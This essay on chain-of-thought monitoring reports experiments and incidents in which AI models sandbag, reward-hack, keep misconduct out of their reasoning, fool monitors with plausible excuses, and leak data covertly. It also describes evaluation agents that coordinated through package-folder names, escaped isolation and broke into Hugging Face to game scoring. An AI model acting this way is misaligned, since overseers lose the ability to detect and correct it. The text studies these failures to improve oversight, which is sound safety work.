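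An indiscriminate monitor therefore can't get a good score on this metric, but the score doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes. Ghosh's fixed rules caught 27 of 55 cheats and cleared 197 of 202 honest runs, for a g-mean² of 0.48. Another monitor might catch 95% of cheats but clear only half of the honest runs, which also gives 0.48. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs with 100 cheats, Ghosh's rules would miss 51 cheats and wrongly flag about 245 honest runs, while the other monitor would miss 5 and wrongly flag 4,950. A developer with few reviewers could use the rules but probably not the other monitor.

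The score also depends on which model reads the reasoning, since a more capable monitor may find evidence that a weaker one overlooks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* nevertheless treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model that produced the reasoning. That study mainly used Qwen2.5-32B as its monitor, while OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to read Astra's reasoning, so scores from the two cannot be compared.

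Some results are based on very few cases. OpenAI reports an outcome-property result if there are at least three positive cases, and with only three, catching one more raises the true positive rate by 33 percentage points. In one test, Sol's lower score came mostly from two misses. The graders also make mistakes. When OpenAI's staff reviewed one set of apparent misses by hand, they found that in most of them the monitor and the grader had used different standards for what counted, and the model had hidden nothing.

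### Actions, reasoning or both

OpenAI runs these tests with three monitors. Besides the task, one sees only the chain of thought, another sees only the model's actions and final outputs, and the third sees everything. Averaged across the tests, the monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that couldn't. They generally did better still when the model reasoned for longer.

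This average favors reasoning partly because many of the tests concern things that actions seldom show, such as whether a hint influenced an answer. Sandbagging is similar, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made an honest mistake or failed on purpose. Evidence of the difference is more likely to be in the reasoning.

With sabotage, the advantage was reversed. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave its models an ordinary coding task along with secret instructions to do something harmful, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model files, and to hide it. Monitors that could see the models' actions caught significantly more sabotage than those that read only the reasoning. The models hardly ever evaded a sensitive monitor that was built for this evaluation and could see everything. Disabling a monitoring system requires some action, even if the model leaves its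 plan out of its reasoning.

A monitor that sees everything can still be persuaded to drop a correct suspicion. In one case, Astra redirected requests to a server where nobody was monitoring them. Its reasoning described the change as a narrow, permitted test alongside real work, and the monitor did not flag it. Someone who looked only at the redirected requests would not have read that excuse.

OpenAI has also tried giving the monitor a confession, in place of the chain of thought or alongside it. Barak and colleagues report that a confession raised g-mean² in some tests, though the chain of thought often scored higher. They think reward hacking would be a fairer test of confessions, and they see confessions and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. A model writing a confession can draw on its internal states from the original task, including anything it never put into words, whereas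 an outside monitor has only the text.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model separately and found capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's published figures.

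| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of similar length) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning-only monitor caught when the model had orders to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

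The first two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its own reasoning on request. For example, OpenAI asked the models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning, or to think about anything except the question. When Astra was given a trivia question and told not to think about it, it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Its predecessors wrote about the question anyway. A model that can control its reasoning in this way on request could also keep misconduct out of it, though it may never do so.

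Astra could ignore the question in its reasoning because it did not need the reasoning to answer. The third row suggests that the same is now true of much harder problems, although AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. On many more tasks than before, a model could therefore misbehave without leaving any evidence in its chain of thought.

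Monitorability also fell in the standard tests, where nobody encouraged Astra to evade anything. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol, and a monitor that saw everything scored significantly lower. According to OpenAI, the main cause is that Astra writes shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writes none or almost none.

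In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of the same length. That helps explain the decline, but the overseer still has less to read, because Astra writes much less than Sol did at the same medium effort setting. Astra's wording is also less direct than Sol's in places. When Astra got around a rule in one coding test, it tended to describe the workaround as a normal way of organizing code, while Sol more often wrote explicitly that it was bypassing the constraint.

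Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but in at least one test this was no reason for more confidence in external monitoring. Both models had secretly leaked the same confidential figures in a document. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image data, whereas Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text. OpenAI concluded that Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the leak, and that it was no less intent on hiding it.

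AISI could still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Customers may not see this raw text. AISI received summaries of it through the user API, which customers' programs use to access the model, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. Anyone who plans to monitor a model through summaries should first check how often they appear.

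#### What could have caused it

Press reports linked Astra's decline to its design, describing it as a looped transformer, which runs the same text through some of its layers more than once and can therefore do more reasoning before it writes anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of Astra's reasoning has not moved out of the text, although a smaller change could still matter.

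OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is also fairly confident that training did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent. It found that control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that this increase correlated with the ability to do without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. If the cause is greater general capability, later models will probably be even harder to monitor.

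#### Other developers

Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models". The company still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative, and found no sign that the model spontaneously obscures it. It also found that Argon controls its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length. This is less reassuring than it seems, because Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model.

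Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about Mythos, its most powerful class of models. With the prompt that worked best, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than the earlier Mythos Preview.

All three companies report some difficulty, but nobody can yet say whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman audited what the companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and judged that all three had fully reported how much reasoning adds to monitoring, but only partly reported on the other four conditions. The companies also use different tasks and definitions, and most of the results come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

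### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that the evidence that Astra evades monitoring comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to. It adds that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. If a model rarely misbehaves and evades monitors mainly when told to, a loss of monitorability may do little harm for now.

The distinction between ability and inclination is a fair one, and it applies to the most alarming result in the table. In that experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Only when it also told Astra to avoid detection did the reasoning-only monitor catch fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. When OpenAI merely mentioned that someone was monitoring the reasoning, the monitor did about as well as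 before. (In a different test, the same knowledge was enough to make Astra's reasoning less revealing.)

But a model's inclination is hard to verify if the model can hide it this well. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring had access to the whole record, yet it caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on these questions, whatever the instructions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

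OpenAI infers that Astra can evade monitors only when the misconduct does not require written reasoning. It asked Astra to secretly solve math problems while doing software work and to hide the answers in its code. The problems were hard enough that Astra needed written reasoning to solve them, and a monitor with full access caught it every time.

This was an easy case for the monitor, which was instructed to look for irrelevant math during software work. Reasoning about misconduct may look much more like reasoning about the task. When Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored server, it didn't need to hide its reasoning in code, because it could describe the change as part of the job. The experiment is good evidence that Astra can't conceal a long, unrelated calculation, but weaker evidence that it can't conceal misconduct that has a plausible excuse.

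OpenAI's reply also does not explain the decline in the standard tests. Nobody told Astra to evade anything in those tests, yet its reasoning still gave monitors less useful information.

The fall in misconduct is the stronger part of OpenAI's case. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and simulated how Sol and Astra would each have continued them. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

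However, OpenAI counted the misconduct with a monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor. Similarly, parents who discover half as many broken rules as last year can't tell from that alone whether their daughter is behaving better or hiding more. If Astra's serious misconduct were as common as Sol's, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch it (34 ÷ 73 = 0.47). That seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data, which OpenAI expects a monitor to catch even without any reasoning to read. It is more plausible for deception, where OpenAI also found fewer flags.

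A test by Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluates models for deception, supports the same conclusion. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for Sol. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test (41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one). Apollo therefore does not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about how well-behaved the model is.

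The 2025 paper, which Pachocki co-wrote according to TNW, had asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability, released Astra, and said that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit", which it did not specify. Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, now works at OpenAI. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes him as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

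## How surveillance and punishment change what is disclosed

Parents who read their daughter's diary may learn a lot at first, but much less once she finds out and can leave out whatever she wants to hide. If they punish her for what they read, she has a good reason to leave things out. Overseers who read a model's reasoning or ask it for reports run a similar risk, because how they respond to one disclosure can change what the model discloses next.

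### Privacy and secrecy in families

The most direct study of this risk, *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), followed 497 Dutch adolescents and both their parents for three years, starting when the children were about 13. The more adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the less their mothers and fathers reported knowing about them a year later.

Secrecy partly explained why mothers reported knowing less when their adolescents felt invaded. These adolescents were more secretive, their mothers noticed, and the mothers who noticed reported knowing less. The researchers did not find this pattern for fathers, so the fathers' result remains unexplained.

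The study concluded that invading adolescents' privacy is counterproductive for parents who want to stay informed. This is plausible, but secrecy could also lead to invasion. A girl who has started drinking may become secretive, and her parents may grow suspicious and search her room. Invasion and secrecy would both rise, and her parents would know less, even if the search had no effect on what she told them. The researchers measured invasion a year before knowledge, which makes this explanation less likely, but the parents' suspicion could have begun before either was measured.

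The parents were also reporting what they believed they knew. A mother who searches her child's bedroom and finds a vape learns that she knew less than she thought, so she may report knowing less about her child even though she now knows more.

This study counts parents as invading an adolescent's privacy only if the adolescent perceived it. A mother who read her twelve-year-old's phone at night would have counted as respecting the girl's privacy as long as the girl didn't know. The results therefore can't show what happens when parents search without the adolescent noticing.

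Even open questions can feel intrusive. Hawk, Hale and colleagues (2008), in *Adolescents' perceptions of privacy invasion in reaction to parental solicitation and control*, surveyed 307 Dutch adolescents twice and found that parents' questions predicted later feelings of invasion. Parents' rules also predicted these feelings among adolescents who got on better with their parents, particularly boys. In the Swedish within-family study, adolescents told their parents more in the year after their parents had asked more than usual. The findings are compatible because adolescents can answer their parents' questions and still find them intrusive.

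Whether an adolescent resents being monitored probably depends on whether he thinks his parent has a right to know. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 longitudinal studies, cites research in which parents came to see their own authority as less legitimate as their children grew up. An adolescent may stop talking about his friendships because he no longer feels obliged to, without meaning to deceive anyone.

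Some teenagers lie, tell part of the truth or keep secrets to avoid disapproval. Suppose a girl mentions at dinner that her friends were drinking, and her parents take away her phone for a month. She learns that mentioning such things can get her punished. If her parents had instead asked how she got home and thanked her for telling them, she would have had less reason to keep quiet next time.

The meta-analysis also reports how much communication changes with age in ordinary families. It gives these changes as Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations.

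| Measure | Change during adolescence (d) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Parental control | −0.40 | 17 |
| Parental knowledge | −0.25 | 9 |
| Solicitation, according to parents | −0.24 | 9 |
| Solicitation, according to adolescents | 0.04 (no detectable change) | 8 |
| Secrecy | 0.19 | 6 |
| Disclosure | −0.15 | 15 |

Adolescents tell their parents slightly less and hide slightly more as they get older. If parents install a tracking app when their daughter is 14 and find her more secretive at 15, they can't conclude that the app caused the change. Secrecy also rose while parents were relaxing their rules, so giving adolescents more freedom evidently doesn't stop them from keeping secrets.

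Parents thought they were asking fewer questions, but adolescents noticed no change. The meta-analysis suggests that questions may do more harm as adolescents come to see their parents' involvement as less legitimate. That would explain why a father who asks half as many questions about Saturday evening can seem just as nosy as before.

### Penalizing suspicious reasoning

A developer who finds plans to cheat in a model's chain of thought can reduce the reward whenever a monitor flags such a plan. Baker and colleagues tried this in 2025 and showed that the penalty can remove the visible evidence faster than it removes the behavior, according to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026). *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the effect on models that anyone can download.

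An invented example shows why this happens. Passing the tests earns 1 point, a flag from the monitor subtracts 1 point, and the task is so hard that an honest attempt passes only 10% of the time.

| What the model does | Average reward from tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

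The penalty gives honest work a higher reward than open cheating, so it may work at first. But a model's attempts vary, and in one of them it may eventually cheat without mentioning it. That attempt gets the highest reward, so training makes similar attempts more likely. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone and has no information about the monitor.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observed this sequence in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on short programming tasks. For each task, the model could see two tests but not a third. It could earn the full reward by writing code that worked only for the two visible tests. The researchers first trained it on a few examples of this cheating so that it would try it. A second copy of Qwen read the first model's reasoning,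 and the reward was higher when this monitor detected no cheating.

The model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. It then went back to cheating, with reasoning that fooled the monitor.

A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for one model trained in this way, chosen because it often cheated and concealed it. The model cheated in 86.3% of its answers, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating.

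In the earlier experiments, the model that had learned to fool its monitor still scored 4 out of 4 for legibility on the programming tasks, so the problem could not be detected from the quality of its writing.

Once a monitor's score affects the reward, the score also stops being good evidence that the penalty has worked. Zhou and Tao trained a Llama model on similar tasks and penalized it more the earlier it settled on its answer in its reasoning. A model that copies the expected output into its code can settle on it at once. They tried two versions of this measure, with three training runs each. At the end, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs, but hidden tests showed cheating rates of 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three.

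The penalty may still have helped, since a single run without a monitor ended with 98% cheating. But only the hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, could show which of the six runs had turned out better.

Zhou and Tao also tried a probe that read the model's activations. They validated it at one position in the text before training, but during training it read a different one. Its suspicion scores were practically zero from the start, while all three models ended up cheating at least 95% of the time.

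### Losing evidence without penalizing it

Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the reward doesn't depend on that reasoning. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so habits that training rewards in one can spread to the other, an effect researchers call spillover. Similarly, a boy whose parents praise his polite thank-you letters might start to write a politer diary. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which grading only a model's outputs made its reasoning less revealing, even on other kinds of tasks.

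Anwar and colleagues found that a model's reasoning could also become misleading when training did not penalize it. In one environment, a faulty grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a math problem. In another, the model had to translate theorems into a formal language, but the grader checked only whether the translation was grammatically valid, so a trivial statement would pass. In both, the model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding a penalty from a monitor made this worse.

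Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied faulty rewards more systematically. They trained three models on three tasks in which the reward contradicted the purpose of the task:

- The model had to stay within a word limit, but earned the reward for exceeding it.
- It had to compare two responses that people liked equally, but earned more for favoring the one from Google's Gemini.
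- It had to write correct code, but earned the reward only if the code passed some of the tests and failed others.

After training with an incorrect reward, the models did what it favored in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained with a correct reward. Their reasoning mostly still discussed the stated task. For example, a model would plan how to stay within the word limit and then write three times as much. A monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. A more capable monitor helped only slightly, because much of the evidence was not in the text.

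Few real rewards are as perverse as these, so the 18% is probably a poor estimate of what a developer would see in practice. But it seems a reward can make models harder to monitor without directly contradicting their instructions. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit, so that long answers no longer violated the instructions, two of the three models became even harder to monitor.

#### When OpenAI graded reasoning by mistake

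In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its grading models had been able to see the chains of thought of the newer models they were grading during training. OpenAI had not intended this, and found the mistake when it built a system to scan earlier training runs for it. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability.

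OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence:

- Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores that the graders gave.
- Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score.
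- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose, and various amounts of this did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more training samples than the accident had in any released model.

The review mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise cause. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned wanting power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader had marked down only those attempts. Those would make up about 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The average grade would hardly change, and the monitorability score might not change at all. But OpenAI trains on such a large scale that even these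 few penalties could teach the model to stop mentioning wanting power.

Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened. That number is a guess, but an average can clearly stay the same while the most important sentences disappear. For example, parents may hear as much as ever about school and friends after their daughter stops mentioning a particular boy.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake on a larger share of its training. Graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The review nevertheless warns against focusing too much on such accidents. Spillover may do more damage, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on uninformative reasoning.

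### When a model learns that somebody is reading

The models in Zhou and Tao's experiments received no information about the monitor, but the penalty still shaped their reasoning. Information about a monitor can also have an effect without any penalty.

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on invented documents that taught them to hide product defects from customers. They then trained some of the models on more of these documents and others on documents describing a monitor that reads chains of thought. Training on the monitor documents raised the rate of undetected deception from 1.7% to 25.7% in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, even though the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. The effect was weaker on a harder task, stealing login credentials, where the model depended more on its written reasoning.

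Simply telling GPT-6 Astra about a monitor can have a similar effect. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told that a monitor was present, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that read only the reasoning. OpenAI did not see GPT-5.6 Sol try to evade monitoring because it had been told about a monitor. But the same information made little difference when OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions.

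Before Astra, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this could change if models learned to reshape their reasoning when they knew someone was monitoring it. It therefore began to measure how often a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning. Over two model generations, the success rate rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 60.9% for Astra.

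This and Astra's reaction to being told about a monitor are together a good reason not to assume a model reasons the same way whether or not it has information about who is reading.

Keeping monitors secret is not a promising solution. Models train on vast amounts of public text, which presumably includes research papers about monitoring them.

### Training reasoning to be more informative

If training can make reasoning less informative, it should also be possible to reverse the process. The obvious approach is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges its conduct correctly, but that requires somebody to know which answers were cheats. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward is:

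reward = log (probability of the answer given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of the answer given each piece of reasoning written for the same task)

Suppose a model attempts a task four times. One answer has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that came before it, but 0.2 given the reasoning from each of the other three attempts. The four probabilities average 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the model had written the same bland text every time, the answer would be equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, and the reward would be log(1), or 0. The model therefore gets no reward for bland reasoning that could precede either a cheat or an honest solution.

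No monitor takes part in this training, so the model can't learn to fool one. The training also includes a constraint that discourages the model from changing which answer follows from a given piece of reasoning, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by developing a private code.

The researchers tried the method on the model that had cheated in 86.3% of its answers. The table converts their average rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 answers.

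| | Before | Retrained without the constraint | Retrained with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 112 | 207 | 486 |
| Cheats | 863 | 107 | 266 |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 12 | 58 | 99 |
| Cheats that the monitor missed | 851 | 49 | 167 |
| False alarms | 4 | 179 | 29 |

With the constraint, missed cheats fell from 851 to 167, mostly because the model cheated less. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating, it would have missed 262 of the 266 cheats, so better detection accounts for the fall from 262 to 167. Without the constraint, the monitor missed even fewer cheats, but it raised many more false alarms, and more than two thirds of the model's answers failed even the visible tests.

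The method also worked on a model the researchers had trained with Haskins and colleagues' recipe. After retraining, the model denied product defects 24.5% of the time, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers repaired problems they had created themselves. Nobody has shown that the method works on concealment that arises on its own in a more capable model, or that the improvement lasts through further training that rewards evasion. A model may also find easy ways to earn the reward. When Anwar and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b that the grader favored reasoning that made its answer predictable, the share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Explicit attempts to exploit the grader rose only from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the model answered about nine questions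 in ten correctly, but a monitor learns little from a repeated answer about how the model reached it.

Yan and Hewitt propose a method for cases where the reward is faulty. After an initial training run, a second model analyzes the answers and their rewards to describe what the reward actually favors, for example that answers over the word limit score best. The developer then trains a fresh model and includes this description in half of the attempts, so that the model learns to state the real goal in its reasoning.

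The monitor then flagged 85% of the cheating instead of 18%. The models still cheated 79% of the time, down from 87%, so the method mainly made them more open about cheating. The method also led the monitor to flag more innocent answers, including some from models trained with a correct reward.

### Keeping detection apart from punishment

Adolescents and models can both become less open under surveillance, but for different reasons. A girl who hides more after her parents search her room may resent the search or want to protect her independence. She has to notice the search first, and her reaction depends on what she thinks her parents are entitled to know. A penalty in training can make a model less open without the model being aware of the penalty or resenting it, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward. The models that learned about monitors from documents are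 more like the girl, since they responded to information about who was reading, but nothing in that experiment suggests that they resented being monitored.

The remedies differ too. Parents can apologize, explain what worried them, or agree on rules for checking a phone. Developers have no reason to expect an apology to restore a model's reasoning, so they have to remove the pressure or retrain the model. But they can read millions of chains of thought without changing the model, as long as the results stay out of its training. Parents who read a diary every evening can't be equally sure that nothing will change.

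Developers should not reduce a model's reward because of evidence of misconduct that the model supplied. A monitor can read the model's reasoning, but its verdict should not affect the reward. The rule that a confession can't reduce a model's reward for its main answer follows the same principle. Developers who train against a monitor need another check that never influences training, such as Zhou and Tao's hidden tests.

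Not grading a model's reasoning directly doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, but Astra still became harder to monitor.

The rule also has a serious drawback. Suppose a monitor finds that a model cheated in 300 of 1,000 training attempts and earned the full reward each time. If the developer leaves those rewards unchanged to protect the evidence, training will reinforce the cheating. The developer also loses any deterrent effect a penalty might have had.

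Parents who promise never to punish honesty still have to respond when their daughter tells them that a drunk friend drove her home. They can offer to pick her up next time instead of grounding her. Similarly, a developer can repair the faulty test that the model exploited. Cheating on that task then no longer benefits the model, whether or not it mentions the cheating.

This still leaves some pressure toward silence. If the developer finds faulty tests mainly by reading about them in the model's reasoning, the ones left unrepaired will be those the model exploits without comment, and they will keep rewarding silent cheating. The pressure should be weaker than a direct penalty would create, because each repair affects silent and open cheating on that task equally.

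A developer can also step in without changing the reward. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra can alert people who are able to stop the model's work. This may prevent the immediate damage, but it doesn't make the model less likely to try again.

Correcting the model will sometimes be worth the loss of evidence. If a model deletes users' files, the developer can penalize the deletions and then check the file system to see whether they have stopped. Deliberate underperformance is harder to check because the answers alone don't reveal it. If the only sign of intent is a sentence in the model's reasoning, and training penalizes that sentence, the developer may never find out whether the model has stopped underperforming on purpose or has only stopped writing about it.

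## Checking conduct with evidence the model does not supply

If a model deletes a user's files, the file system will show that they are gone, whatever the model writes about it. Parents get the same kind of evidence when they mark the level on a bottle of gin before they go out. The mark can show that somebody drank from the bottle while they were away, but not who or why.

An overseer can collect such evidence by recording what a model does, planting opportunities to misbehave, or measuring activations inside the network. All three methods can reveal conduct that a model would never disclose, but they seldom show what the model was trying to do.

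### Records of actions and their effects

The harness that carries out a model's commands can record every command. Other systems can record the effects, such as changed files, network connections and payments. These records are most useful for catching actions that are wrong whatever the agent's reason, such as connecting to a forbidden server.

Monitors are much worse at catching misconduct made up of ordinary steps. Suppose an agent secretly favors an airline that has the best flight for about one trip in five. An unbiased agent would book that airline about 10 times in 50 trips. If the agent books it 30 times, chance is not a plausible explanation, because 30 is about seven standard deviations above the expected number. But each booking could have an innocent explanation, so someone who checked them one at a time might approve all 50. Even the total doesn't reveal the motive, since the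 agent may have secret instructions or the user may collect that airline's points. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues' monitors missed so much of the misconduct that agents reported with a dedicated tool.

The drawbacks of checking depend partly on when it happens. Reading the records afterward lets the agent work without interruption, but the damage may already be done. The alternative is to check each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such checks also stop some honest work. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* says the model's safety checks can interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security work.

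Records are also only as trustworthy as the systems that keep them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts and outputs as untrusted, and protect the recording and display systems as security-critical infrastructure. He adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding their misconduct from human reviewers.

### Planted opportunities to misbehave

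An overseer who plants opportunities to misbehave, as Ghosh did with the altered tests, can count how much misconduct a method misses.

OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A model gets a difficult or impossible hacking task and a chance to go beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

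A score of zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out rare misconduct. A model that misbehaved in 1% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a million similar tasks in real use, it would misbehave about 10,000 times.

Planted tests also take work to build, because somebody has to imagine the misconduct and stage it convincingly. They don't detect misconduct that nobody imagined. A model that passes may have respected the limits, failed to notice the opportunity, or recognized the test.

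### Measuring activations

A model's activations, the values its network computes internally, could in principle reveal things that its actions don't, such as whether the model represented a false statement as true. Using them this way requires access to those values, which customers of a commercial model normally lack, and a detector that has been tested on known cases.

Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labeled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made the model more likely to choose blackmail or cheating. An overseer might use a signal like this to decide which runs to examine first, but it would be poor evidence of misconduct by itself, since a model under pressure may still behave well.

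Lie detectors are meant to provide more direct evidence, but the activation-based ones in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did much worse on lies that a model told without being instructed to. If the scores for lies and for truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the overseer accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector with an AUC of 0.90, the lowest for instructed lies, would catch about 57% of them. For uninstructed lies, a detector with the best AUC, 0.72, would catch about 21%, and one with the worst, 0.53, would catch about 6%, barely more than the 5% caught by flagging answers at random.

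The main alternative is to get a dishonest model to tell the truth. In Anthropic's tests, however, about a third of answers were still not honest after honesty fine-tuning, and Hopkins and colleagues' more recent method worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The results come from different models and measures, so they don't establish which approach is better, but any of them would let a substantial share of lies through.

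A detector can also fail without giving any sign of it, as Zhou and Tao's probe did.

### Auditing a model with a known hidden objective

Researchers can test all these methods together by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective.

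The three teams that could examine the model's internal values and its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways designed to expose its behavior, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret.

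This is good evidence that access matters, although a single team's failure can't show whether it most needed the internal values or the training data. The setup also favored searching the training data, because the researchers had taught the model about reward models' flaws through documents that a search could find. The teams also knew there was something to look for, which an overseer in ordinary use doesn't.

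### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident shows how useful external evidence can be, and how easily people can fail to act on it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

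The agents all had access to an internal store of software packages. They found they could message one another by creating folders there with the messages as names. They then used flaws in the store to reach the internet and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

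In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three alerts from its monitoring systems:

| Date | What set off the alert | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents were scanning the internal network | Traced it to the evaluation and its message board, and let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | The package store had stopped working | Found that agents had taken control of it, replaced it and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
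| July 19 | Unusual requests came from accounts linked to the store | Stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

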